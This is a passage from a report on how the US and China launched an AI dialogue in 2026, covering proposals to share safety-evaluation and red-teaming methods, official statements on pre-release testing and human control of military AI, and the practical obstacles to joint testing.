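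Some Chinese experts wanted testing on the agenda. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested that China and the United States share evaluation methods and red-teaming experience. But Cai said China would not accept being "folded passively" into assessment frameworks that Washington alone defines, an understandable condition after the reports on DeepSeek.

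In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments formally announced the dialogue, along with a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither quoted passage mentions testing.

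Bessent went further in November, saying that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* gives the same account, citing The Hindu. Bessent was stating the US side's expectation, which no Chinese official is known to have confirmed.

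Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) records that the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only Xi's call for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions evaluation.

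As of late November, the American and Chinese governments had not publicly agreed on any test, threshold or list of models. They should be able to exchange methods, because CAISI ran its agent tests of DeepSeek V4 with Inspect, British software that Shanghai AI Laboratory has also used. Exchanging test questions would be harder, since a secret test loses much of its value once a competitor's developers have seen it, and the new American cyber benchmark is classified. Each side would also have to choose a representative, but CAISI has no permanent director and Beijing has not yet said which of its institutes would speak for China.
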